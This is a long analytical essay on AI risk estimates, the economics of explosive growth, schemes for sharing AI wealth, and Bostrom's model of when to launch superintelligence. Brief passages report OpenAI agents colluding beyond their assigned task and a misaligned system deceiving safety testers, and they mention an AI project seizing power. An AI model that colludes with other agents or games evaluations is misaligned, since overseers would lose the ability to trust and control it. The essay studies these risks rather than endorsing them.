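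MIRI would expect this of a market that rewards persistence. Drexler describes the same period differently, writing in AI Prospects that developers increasingly combine several models and organise them around tasks, as he had anticipated. The two descriptions are compatible. An agent that spends a day writing a program has a limited assignment but chooses its own methods, and the measurements don't show whether it has acquired any aim beyond the program.

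Training experiments give more direct evidence on whether people can steer AI. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put it in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs that behave well, and on documents explaining how Claude should act and why, also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score too, but not the results of separate audits.

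Some of the training carried over to very different situations, which is good news for steerability. But the result also resembles the red barn problem, because training could produce a good test score whether or not it improved the model's behaviour generally.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This admission deserves some weight because Anthropic sells Claude and has good reason to want it to look controllable.

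METR also reported in August 2026 that large numbers of OpenAI's agents had communicated with one another and acted together well outside their assigned task. Drexler's safeguards against collusion need testing under similar conditions, with agents that have the opportunity and a reason to cooperate.

None of these systems was a superintelligence. The results support Drexler's view that behaviour depends heavily on how people train and organise AI. They also support MIRI's view that developers can't yet predict which behaviour will last.

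### How likely do experts think catastrophe is?

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times. Its latest published results are from 2023, and a 2024 round was still unpublished in October 2025. For the 2023 survey, the group wrote to about 20,000 researchers and 2,778 took part, according to its *FAQ*. One question, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

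The mean is higher than the median because some respondents gave very high probabilities. The median describes the typical respondent, but someone who trusted all respondents equally and wanted a single probability would use the mean.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that such scenarios distract from harms AI already causes, including discrimination and privacy violations. Others suspect that worried researchers were more likely to answer the survey. AI Impacts replies that its invitation didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. It still regards the numbers as rough estimates.

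The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked the panel about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years. In an earlier project, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger discussed it and gave forecasts.

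| Respondents | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% (median) |
| Panel experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people, by 2100, after slow AI progress | 2% (median) |
| Panel experts, May–June 2026 | The same, after rapid AI progress by 2030 | 10% (median) |
| Panel experts, May–June 2026 | An AI event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | 62% (median) |
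| Concerned participants in the collaboration | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical participants in the collaboration | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| MIRI's research leadership | Extinction, if governments don't respond aggressively and soon | Over 90% |

#### How the question changes the answer

The events in the table overlap only partly. An AI takeover that kept everyone alive and comfortable would count as disempowerment in the researchers' survey but not as a catastrophe for the panel. An engineered plague that killed a billion people would count as a catastrophe for the panel even if humanity recovered completely.

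The collaboration used a strict definition that covered only human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. When the organisers asked instead about the death of more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the median sceptic gave 1 percent, about eight times the median under the strict definition, and the median concerned participant gave 32 percent. A 2022 forecasting tournament showed a similar gap for risks from all causes. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction.

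Conditions matter just as much. The panel's experts thought catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if AI progressed rapidly. Suppose slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, and someone gave rapid progress a 30 percent chance. The overall risk would then be

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%.

At a 90 percent chance of rapid progress, the risk would be 9.2 percent. The panel has underestimated the speed of AI before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to reach 33 percent on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed. Because the panel considers the risk higher when progress is rapid, underestimating the speed of AI would also lead it to underestimate the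 risk.

Who is asked can matter more than either. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk* answered an adapted version of the question put to the researchers, before a public event on the subject, and their mean answer was 50.5 percent. The audience had chosen to attend, the wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers replied.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected answers to the researchers' question from 241 AI models. Because these models learned from human writing, their agreement is hardly independent evidence.

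#### Individual judgments

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists risk estimates from well-known people in the field, ranging from below 0.01 percent for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun to 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. These estimates don't all refer to the same event. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the wording of two. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, put a 20 percent probability on AI turning out "catastrophic", and Amodei gave 10 to 25 percent for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Neither phrase necessarily means that everyone dies.

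MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton suggesting a 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the next 20 years, and also saying that the risk "of the existential threat" is more than 50 percent. The second estimate has no deadline and may cover more than extinction.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Forbes Australia reported him as saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists an earlier figure of 46 percent for him. His new warning covers a short period but gives no probability, so readers can't tell from it how much his estimate has changed.

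Some of the disagreement comes from multiplying many uncertain steps, which turns modest differences at each step into large differences in the final estimate. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the argument for catastrophe into six premises, each conditional on the ones before. Someone who gives every premise an 80 percent chance gets a total of 26 percent, while someone who gives each 60 percent gets just under 5 percent.

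#### Estimates of good outcomes

In the 2023 survey, 68 percent of researchers thought good outcomes from smarter-than-human AI were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely good outcomes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was also fairly hopeful in spring 2026. About 58 percent of experts and 70 percent of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. In the panel's tenth survey, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, forecasters linked rapid AI progress to a ten-year rise in life expectancy and more than a million fewer deaths from certain diseases.

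These aren't probabilities of a Paretotopia, because average life expectancy could rise by ten years while a billion people gained nothing, and a benefit to the United States might come at another country's expense.

### Odds and options

Drexler doesn't offer a probability of his own. "Predictions and odds are for spectators; participants weigh options," he writes in AI Prospects. He explains in *AI Options, not 'Optimism'* that a spectator starts with the present and estimates where events will lead, while a participant starts with a successful outcome and works backward to find out what it would require, as an engineer does when designing something new.

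In his view, superintelligence "must be steerable, or nothing else matters". Planners should therefore assume that it will be steerable, and that it will help them with their other problems. Suppose that verifying a treaty has an 80 percent chance of working with the help of steerable superintelligence and a 10 percent chance without it. If the chance of steering is 50 percent, the overall chance of successful verification is

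0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%.

But if failed steering leaves everyone dead or powerless, verification is useless, so someone deciding whether to work on verification should use the 80 percent. Drexler is right about this, and his point corrects the common mistake of multiplying the odds of solving several problems that look nearly impossible today, when solving one could make the others much easier.

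The method fails when the options affect the chance of steering. Suppose a government can build autonomous agents, which have a 50 percent chance of remaining under control and would then produce a future worth 100. Or it can use Drexler's slower arrangement, which has an 80 percent chance and would produce a future worth 70, because human approval delays the benefits. Failure is worth 0 in both cases. If the government assumes success, it will choose the agents. But once it includes the odds, the agents are worth 50 and the slower arrangement 56, so it should choose the slower arrangement. Without odds, Drexler can't explain why anyone should accept the delay his safeguards cause.

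He does estimate the odds, though without a number. He writes that if people manage superintelligence successfully and have well-informed policies, their chance of solving many other problems will be "substantial". AI Impacts argues more generally that people who decide whether to rush or regulate a technology are already guessing about its benefits and harms, even when they don't say so.

Drexler has a stronger case against treating p(doom) as a single forecast, because the probability depends on what people do. MIRI's figure of over 90 percent, for example, assumes that governments fail to act. Someone deciding what to do needs to know how much each option would change the odds, which a single overall number can't show. Rough estimates may be enough. In the government's choice, the autonomous agents are better only if their chance of staying under control is above 56 percent. MIRI would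 put that chance far below 56 percent and most of the surveyed researchers would put it far above, so they would choose differently even if they agreed about everything else.

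## Would the gains be large, and would they be shared?

Even if people managed to steer superintelligence, they would reach a Paretotopia only if the economy grew enormously and almost everyone got a worthwhile part of the growth. Either can happen without the other. Total wealth could grow a thousandfold while most people stayed as poor as they are now, or a country could divide a 5 percent gain fairly without changing anyone's life much.

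### How long a thousandfold expansion takes

Drexler's thousandfold expansion amounts to about ten doublings. The time it takes depends on the growth rate.

| Annual growth | Years to a thousandfold expansion | Size of the economy after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 201 | 1.4 times today's |
| 20% | 38 | 6.2 times |
| 30% | 26 | 13.8 times |
| 100% | 10 | 1,024 times |

Only the last row falls well within the period that governments plan for. Many economic arguments about advanced AI concern annual growth of 30 percent or a little more, which would make the economy about 14 times as large in a decade. That might be enough for Drexler's purposes. In the earlier example of two rivals, A would need an 82 percent chance of success to justify a grab if the economy grew fourteenfold, compared with 92 percent if it grew a thousandfold.

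### The case for explosive growth

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, explain why automation could raise growth so far above its usual rate. A factory that doubles its machines but not its workers doesn't double its output, because people have to run the machines, and skilled workers can't be manufactured. If AI and robots could do all the work, the economy could expand its workforce by using robots and chips to make more of them, and growth would approach the rate at which computing hardware accumulates, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. Growiec has also shown that automating all of research would be enough, even if people still did some of the production.

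The size of the gains depends on how completely AI automates the work. Suppose a product takes ten hours of human work and AI takes over nine of them. The same workforce can then make at most ten times as much, however fast the AI is. To make a thousand times as much, people would have to spend no more than 36 seconds on each product.

Growiec and Prettner apply this reasoning to managers, politicians and generals. If people keep making the important decisions, those decisions will slow everything else down, so explosive growth requires AI to take over decision-making too. That would be a problem for Drexler, who wants abundance and also wants people to choose the plans. But some decisions don't take longer when more depends on them. Shareholders can approve a merger in an afternoon whether the company is worth a million dollars or a billion. People could therefore keep the power to set goals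 and stop projects, though each person would have to oversee more and more activity.

### What could slow it down

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) divides the usual forecast into two claims. The first is that AI will improve very quickly once it can do all of AI research, which Epoch considers quite plausible. The second is that enough superhuman AI workers could then build such things as molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a couple of years, though hardly anyone has worked out whether they could.

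Epoch wants researchers to choose a particular technology, specify how many AI workers there are and what equipment they can use, and estimate how long the job would take. It knows of only one public attempt, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that its capacity could double in weeks. People also point out that fruit flies double their numbers in days, but Epoch considers this weak evidence about factories.

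Growiec and Prettner mention shortages of energy, weak electric grids, the need to cool computers and limits to how small chips can get, but assume that enough investment will overcome these obstacles. This is easier to believe for a tenfold expansion of the economy than for a thousandfold one. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. An economy a thousand times as large that used energy in the same way would need more than a tenth of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. It could use less by producing more medicine and entertainment and relatively little steel, or it could move industry into space, which would take time.

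Some delays would remain even with unlimited energy. Amodei points out that experiments in biology are slow, and the same is true of testing a bridge or a reactor. Growth of 30 percent a year therefore seems possible if automation is nearly complete, but there is much less support for the 100 percent a year needed for a thousandfold expansion in a decade.

#### How much growth has appeared so far

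In the third quarter of 2026, American businesses outside farming produced 2.6 percent more than a year earlier and 2.4 percent more per hour of work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). At 2.6 percent a year, output would take about 270 years to grow a thousandfold. Productivity has grown by an average of 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5 percent average of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the average since 1947.

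Productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, much faster than over the year as a whole and the fastest since 2020. But the bureau's first estimate was 3.6 percent, which shows how unreliable a single quarter's figure can be. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the year, so robots are not yet transforming American factories.

These figures show that explosive growth hasn't started. They are weaker evidence about whether it will, because the theory predicts a jump only when machines can do nearly everything. Official statistics might also miss some of that growth. Epoch notes that measured growth could even fall during full automation, even if anyone living through it would call the growth explosive.

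### Abundance and extinction in one model

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much risk of extinction such growth would justify. They compare two futures for one typical person. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year and AI doesn't threaten anyone's survival. After a takeover, either the AI serves human interests and consumption grows much faster, or it doesn't and everyone dies at once. They assign death a value of zero and give less weight to later years. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year today.

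The value of a year with consumption *C* is

(*C*^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ),

where *C* = 1 is the minimum needed to survive. A higher θ means that extra wealth adds less to a person's life. As θ approaches 1, this becomes logarithmic utility, which has no upper limit. When θ is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − 1/*C*, so no amount of wealth can make a year worth more than 1.

If growth is 30 percent after a successful takeover, a planner with logarithmic utility would accept a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction. With θ at 2, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the highest acceptable risk is about 1 in 87,000. They conclude that a well-meaning planner would almost always refuse to build such AI unless it was nearly certain to be safe.

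The second result depends heavily on how they measure consumption today. Their published figures fit a starting value of *C* = 47,000, meaning that a typical person already consumes 47,000 times the minimum for survival. This looks like a yearly amount in dollars, with the minimum set at one dollar. A year of present life is then worth

1 − 1/47,000 = 0.99998,

so unlimited wealth could add almost nothing to it. If the minimum were about $940 a year, *C* would start at 50, and the same model would accept a risk of 1.1 percent. That is almost a thousand times higher, though still below the 5 percent that the median AI researcher gave in the 2023 survey. Their case for caution survives the correction, but the figure of 1 in 87,000 doesn't.

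Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, under logarithmic utility, it would be worth giving up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because at the model's 30 percent growth rate, people's consumption would be only about seven years behind what it would otherwise have been. They reasonably conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe.

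Because the model contains only one typical person, it can't show who gets the wealth. If one person in a hundred received all the growth, average consumption could still rise a thousandfold. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge the problem, writing that even an AI that cared about human welfare might value total consumption and ignore how it is divided.

### Bargaining when nobody needs your work

Suppose a translator's work is worth $50 an hour to an agency. If another translator would charge $45, she can ask for nearly that much. If software does the job equally well for $1, the agency won't pay her more than that, even if its owners have become a thousand times richer.

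Earlier machines replaced some workers but made others more valuable, because people still had to do the remaining tasks. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, explain that the effect on wages depends on how easily an economy can replace human work with automated work. If the two complement each other, automation raises wages. If machines can do almost anything a person can, labour's share of income falls, and retraining doesn't help because machines can do the new job too. Poor countries could suffer even if their workers keep their jobs for a while, since they often rely on cheap labour to industrialise.

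#### Labour's share of income

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that workers received 52.7 percent of the output of American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since its records began in 1947. The peak was 66.2 percent in 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). By a broader measure that covers the whole economy, including government, pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of national income (International Business Times, 2026, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*).

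AI can't be responsible for most of this decline, because the share was already down to between 54 and 57 percent for most of the period since 2010. *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that economists disagree about how much of the decline comes from automation, weaker bargaining power or changes in how businesses record their income. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, blames policy and political institutions much more than technology. EPI (2026) therefore argues that the best AI policy for workers is to strengthen their bargaining position, though this is good advice only while employers still need workers.

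Workers' pay can rise even as their share of income falls. American workers' hourly compensation still rose by 0.7 percent after inflation over the year. If the economy grew a thousandfold while labour's share fell to 1 percent, workers as a group would earn 19 times as much as now. But their share could fall below 1 percent, because the price of machines that can do the same work limits wages, and that price may keep falling.

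People could also benefit as customers. In a November speech reported in Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that if AI companies keep competing, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" whose benefits spread widely, as happened with the internet. If a few companies win, he said, the gains will go increasingly to their owners. He also said AI had displaced relatively few workers so far. O'Keefe and colleagues give reasons to fear that a few companies will win, including the low cost of serving each additional customer and the advantage of using data from one field in another. Even if competition continues, low prices won't much help someone who has no income and needs land.

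#### From wealth to power

Concentrating wealth could also concentrate power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build superintelligence might quickly be able to automate more than 99 percent of the economy, raise its own army, disarm every other military without bloodshed and take control of resources in space. Forethought calls this speculative. If it happened, the project could choose to give power back to everyone else, but nobody could force it to.

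### Would cheap generosity be enough?

Ordinary people might still do well under such a project if its leaders were even slightly generous. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn base their idea of "epsilon-magnanimity" on this hope. In an economy a thousand times as large as today's, the leaders could give every person ten times today's average income and keep 99 percent of output for themselves.

Giving everyone today's average income would take half of all output once the economy had doubled, about 7 percent after ten years of 30 percent growth, and 0.1 percent after the economy had grown a thousandfold. Machines could make most human work unnecessary well before the thousandfold point, so for a decade or more, people might have little to bargain with while supporting them was still expensive.

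The low cost of sharing also doesn't give anyone a reason to share. Someone who doesn't care at all about strangers will give them nothing, even if it would cost only a billionth of output. A leader who wants to dominate others may even see their prosperity as a loss, because people with their own money, land and computers are harder to control. They might provide food and entertainment but refuse to let anyone else own a data centre.

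Defenders of the argument can reply that most people care at least a little about others, and that even that would be enough. This is plausible for a person chosen at random, but less so for someone who has just won a struggle for total power.

The gains would be more likely to be shared if several people held power. Suppose each potential leader has a 50 percent chance of being generous. With a single leader, humanity has a 50 percent chance of generous treatment. With ten leaders who each control a tenth of the economy and decide independently, the chance that at least one is generous is 99.9 percent. If the economy had grown a thousandfold, that one leader could match all of today's output by giving away 1 percent of their holdings. More leaders would also make it more likely that at least one was malicious. If each had a 10 percent chance of being malicious, the risk would rise from 10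 percent with one leader to 65 percent with ten. Dividing power is therefore safest when the other leaders can stop a malicious one from harming people outside that leader's territory.

### Agreeing to share in advance

If nobody can count on generosity, people need a claim on the wealth that will hold even after they lose the power to demand it. There are several proposals for creating one.

#### The windfall clause

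O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate a meaningful part of their profits if those profits ever become extraordinarily large. Their example threshold is 1 percent of the world's output, now roughly $1.2 trillion a year. Below it, a company would owe little or nothing, so signing costs a company little while a windfall seems unlikely. This is also why they think American law would allow such a contract, even though directors must act in their company's interest.

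The donations could go to people anywhere, whereas most taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them. This makes the clause a better fit for a Paretotopia than most national schemes.

A company's contract to share its profits would hold only if courts could still enforce it once the company was richer than most governments. The company might put its revenue into expansion and report little profit, or move its best systems to another firm that had never signed. A government that took over the company could cancel the contract. The recipients would be safer if they had the right to inspect the accounts and already held some of the company's shares as security.

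#### Public ownership

Shares give people a claim before any windfall arrives. Alaska has used a similar approach with oil since 1976. Fortune (2026) reports that the state's $91 billion Permanent Fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, which reached more than $3,200 in 2022 and is $1,200 for 2026. The fund also helps pay for the state budget, so residents and the state government compete for the money.

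In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a national version, a public fund that AI companies would help to start and that would eventually pay dividends to Americans, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers*. In July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported very preliminary talks about giving the US government 5 percent of the company, in the hope that other AI developers would do the same. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time levy of 50 percent of the stock of the most important AI companies, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* (2026).

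The size of the stake matters. Suppose AI companies one day made profits equal to today's American economy, about $33 trillion a year, and paid them all out. A 5 percent stake would bring each American about $4,800 a year, which would not replace most people's wages, while a 50 percent stake would bring about $48,000.

A public stake also gives the government a reason to protect the company's profits. Axios points out that the government would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. An independent fund without voting rights could reduce that conflict, but it would give the public less control over the company. Even a perfectly fair American fund would leave out nearly everyone, because Americans are only about 4 percent of humanity.

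#### Worldwide ownership

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes opening AI companies to investors around the world. One or more corporations would develop advanced AI under rules set by a government, with stronger corporate governance and protection against the seizure of investors' property. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo", or at least roughly similar to it. He sees its familiarity as an advantage, because people have long experience with property rights and very little with new world institutions.

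The plan would give foreign governments and citizens a stake in the leading company's success, which might make them less afraid of it. But the right to invest doesn't help people who have nothing to invest. If shares rose a thousandfold, $100 worth would become $100,000, but a subsistence farmer without savings would gain nothing. To reach almost everyone, governments or donors would have to buy shares for the poor while the shares were still affordable.

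Foreign owners would also depend on the company's home country to respect their property. That country currently has reasons to do so, since other countries could retaliate or stop investing. If superintelligence made the country invulnerable and self-sufficient, neither threat would matter. Bostrom's protection against expropriation would then need support from something harder to remove than a law, such as essential data centres in several countries.

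#### Transfers

A government could also tax the owners of AI and give the money to everyone else. This doesn't require citizens to own anything, and it can begin quickly. OpenAI's April proposals include safety nets that respond fast when people lose work, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). A payment set as a percentage of national output would grow with the economy, whereas a fixed sum would soon become trivial.

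Transfers are the easiest arrangement to reverse, because a legislature can repeal them the next year. They last as long as recipients can vote out a government that stops paying and the state can tax the owners. Both conditions are less likely to hold if AI companies become more powerful than the state, or if a ruler no longer needs the public's work. People in other countries would have no vote, so worldwide transfers would require a treaty.

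#### Sharing control

People could protect their share of the wealth by keeping some of the power. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a joint project modelled on Intelsat, an organisation through which many countries jointly owned communications satellites. The project would have a monopoly on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. One of its main purposes would be to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

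A monopoly would also leave no competitors that might restrain the project if a group captured its management. Votes on a board might not be enough to stop such a group. Member countries would be better protected if each could withhold something the project needed to run, such as chips, power or the keys to its most capable models.

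## Weighing the gamble for people now alive

However fairly the wealth is divided, people who die before it arrives won't benefit from it. Without radical advances in medicine, nearly everyone now alive will die within a century. In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom asks how much risk of extinction these people should accept for a chance at much longer lives, and how long they should wait before taking that risk.

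Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom replies by comparing it to surgery. Unlike someone who refuses to play roulette, a patient with advanced coronary disease who refuses a bypass still runs a small risk of death every day, and the risks add up. The patient may also do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, as humanity may do better to wait for safer AI. The comparison is imperfect, because a failed launch of superintelligence would also kill everyone who had refused to take the risk.

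### Launch now or never

In the simplest version, people can only launch superintelligence immediately or never. Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years without it, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that rate people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

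(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 percent.

The limit depends on how much life a success would add. If a success left people with 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If people lived to 150, as Amodei forecasts, a 33-year-old would have another 117 years, and the limit would be 66 percent. The limit would also rise if a success made life better. If each year after a success were worth two of today's years, the limit would double to 67 percent in the 60-year case but rise only from 97 to 99 percent in the 1,400-year case.

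A reader in the forum discussion of the paper noticed a footnote that allows the 97 percent to stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, killing 97 percent of people for certain, to give the rest 1,400 years each, would be as good as the gamble. Bostrom replied that the test shows only when launching raises life expectancy, which doesn't make a 97 percent risk acceptable. He added that people may object to very unequal results even when everyone had the same chance beforehand, which does distinguish the two cases. But anyone who also cares whether humanity survives should prefer the certain killing, since it leaves 240 million survivors, and this makes the gamble look worse.

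### Choosing a date

Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, while people go on dying of other causes. To find the delay that gives people the longest life expectancy, Bostrom derives the formula

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

The symbols mean:

- *t*\*: the best number of years to wait
- *p*₀: the probability that a launch today would kill everyone
- *m*₀: the yearly risk of death before a launch, 1/40 or 0.025
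- *m*₁: the yearly risk of death after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007
- *r*: the speed at which safety work reduces the danger. If it removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*).

If the number inside the square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't help and the best delay is zero.

Suppose safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, so that *r* is 0.1054. The fraction (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) then comes to about 5.37. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best delay is

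ln(0.2 × 5.37) / 0.1054 = 0.68 years,

or about 8 months. With a starting risk of 50 percent, it is

ln(0.5 × 5.37) / 0.1054 = 9.4 years.

In both cases the risk has fallen to about 19 percent by the time of the launch. The starting risk doesn't affect this figure because the decision to wait another year depends only on what that year would gain and lose. At 19 percent, another year of safety work lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. In the same year 2.5 percent of people die of other causes, and about four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so these deaths offset the gain. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only while the risk is above about 19 percent, and a higher starting risk means it takes longer to fall to that level.

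The launch date matters much more when the initial risk is 50 percent than when it is 20 percent. At 20 percent, the ideal delay adds less than a year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years, so launching today would be almost as good. At 50 percent, the ideal delay raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910.

The speed of safety work changes the answer more than anything else in the formula.

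| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety work achieves nothing, the formula gives the same 97 percent as the simple test. Very fast progress makes the wait short because the work is soon finished. The longest delays come when the risk starts high and falls slowly. A reader who reprogrammed the model for the forum discussion found a mistake in the published table. For a starting risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the table gives a delay of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

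If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, someone who accepts the median AI researcher's estimate of 5 percent should launch immediately, and someone who accepts MIRI's figure of 90 percent should wait 15 years, a surprisingly short time for such a pessimistic estimate. MIRI's call for a treaty with no end date makes more sense if its researchers also expect safety work to reduce the risk much more slowly than 10 percent a year. Nobody knows how to measure the yearly fall in risk.

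### What changes the answer

#### Time, quality and caution

Bostrom adds three complications one at a time. The table shows the best delay after each addition, with the risk still falling by 10 percent a year.

| Assumptions | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
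| Life after success is also twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| People are also averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting changes these dates only moderately, but it greatly changes the choice between launching now and never launching. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years are worth only 33 undiscounted ones and 40 are worth 18, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. The case for accepting very high risks therefore depends mostly on centuries of life that someone who discounts at this rate hardly values.

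The better people expect life to be after superintelligence, the earlier the best launch date, but only up to a point. With the same discount rate and the same safety progress, even an infinitely good future would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were below 34 percent. Above that, the added safety from waiting outweighs the loss from delay. An enormous benefit can make almost any risk look worthwhile when the alternative is never to launch, but much less so when the launch can be made safer first.

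To model risk aversion, Bostrom uses a curve from health economics studies, in which the value of a lifespan rises with its length to the power 0.74. Someone with these preferences would refuse a gamble with even odds of doubling their remaining life or dying at once, as most people would. But they would accept if the chance of winning were just above 60 percent. Many people would surely want better odds, so the curve may understate their risk aversion.

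#### A burst of safety progress

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, and safety work may not advance at a steady pace. Bostrom expects it to speed up once AGI has been built but not yet widely deployed, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help with their work. In a typical scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five more years and 2 percent after that, so it would nearly halve in the first 1.3 years.

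Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk is now 50 percent, and it falls by 5 percent a year until AGI arrives. The best pause afterwards is 1.3 years, exactly as long as the two fast periods, and the risk at launch is 20 percent. If people could hurry through the first five years, the model's best plan would be to build AGI at once, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch with a risk of 26 percent. This would add six percentage points of risk but bring the benefits five years sooner. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

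The advice to hurry towards AGI and then stop depends heavily on a burst of progress that nobody has observed. Bostrom gives good reasons to expect one, but he chose the rates of progress for illustration and warns readers not to fixate on the numbers.

#### Safety tests

In another version of the model, researchers can learn how dangerous the system is. They start with seven possible levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, and consider them equally likely, which makes the average 50 percent. They test the system each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk. The probability that it fails equals its current risk, so a system with a 20 percent risk fails one test in five. These tests can reveal a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Even so, if researchers tested the system before any safety work had reduced the risk, a single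 pass would lower their average estimate from 50 percent to 20 percent.

When AGI is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. When AGI already exists, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. People do better on average in both cases, because they can launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones.

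But a dangerous system might pass safety tests by deceiving the testers. Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence could understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment or its intelligence, and he sees growing evidence of such awareness in today's systems. If dangerous systems pass as often as safe ones, passing is no evidence of safety, and researchers who trusted the result would launch too early.

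### Old and young, rich and poor

The result for an average person with 40 years left is a poor guide to what a dying patient or a teenager should want. The table applies the formula to three people with different amounts of life left, assuming a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year. The last three columns give each person's life expectancy for three launch dates.

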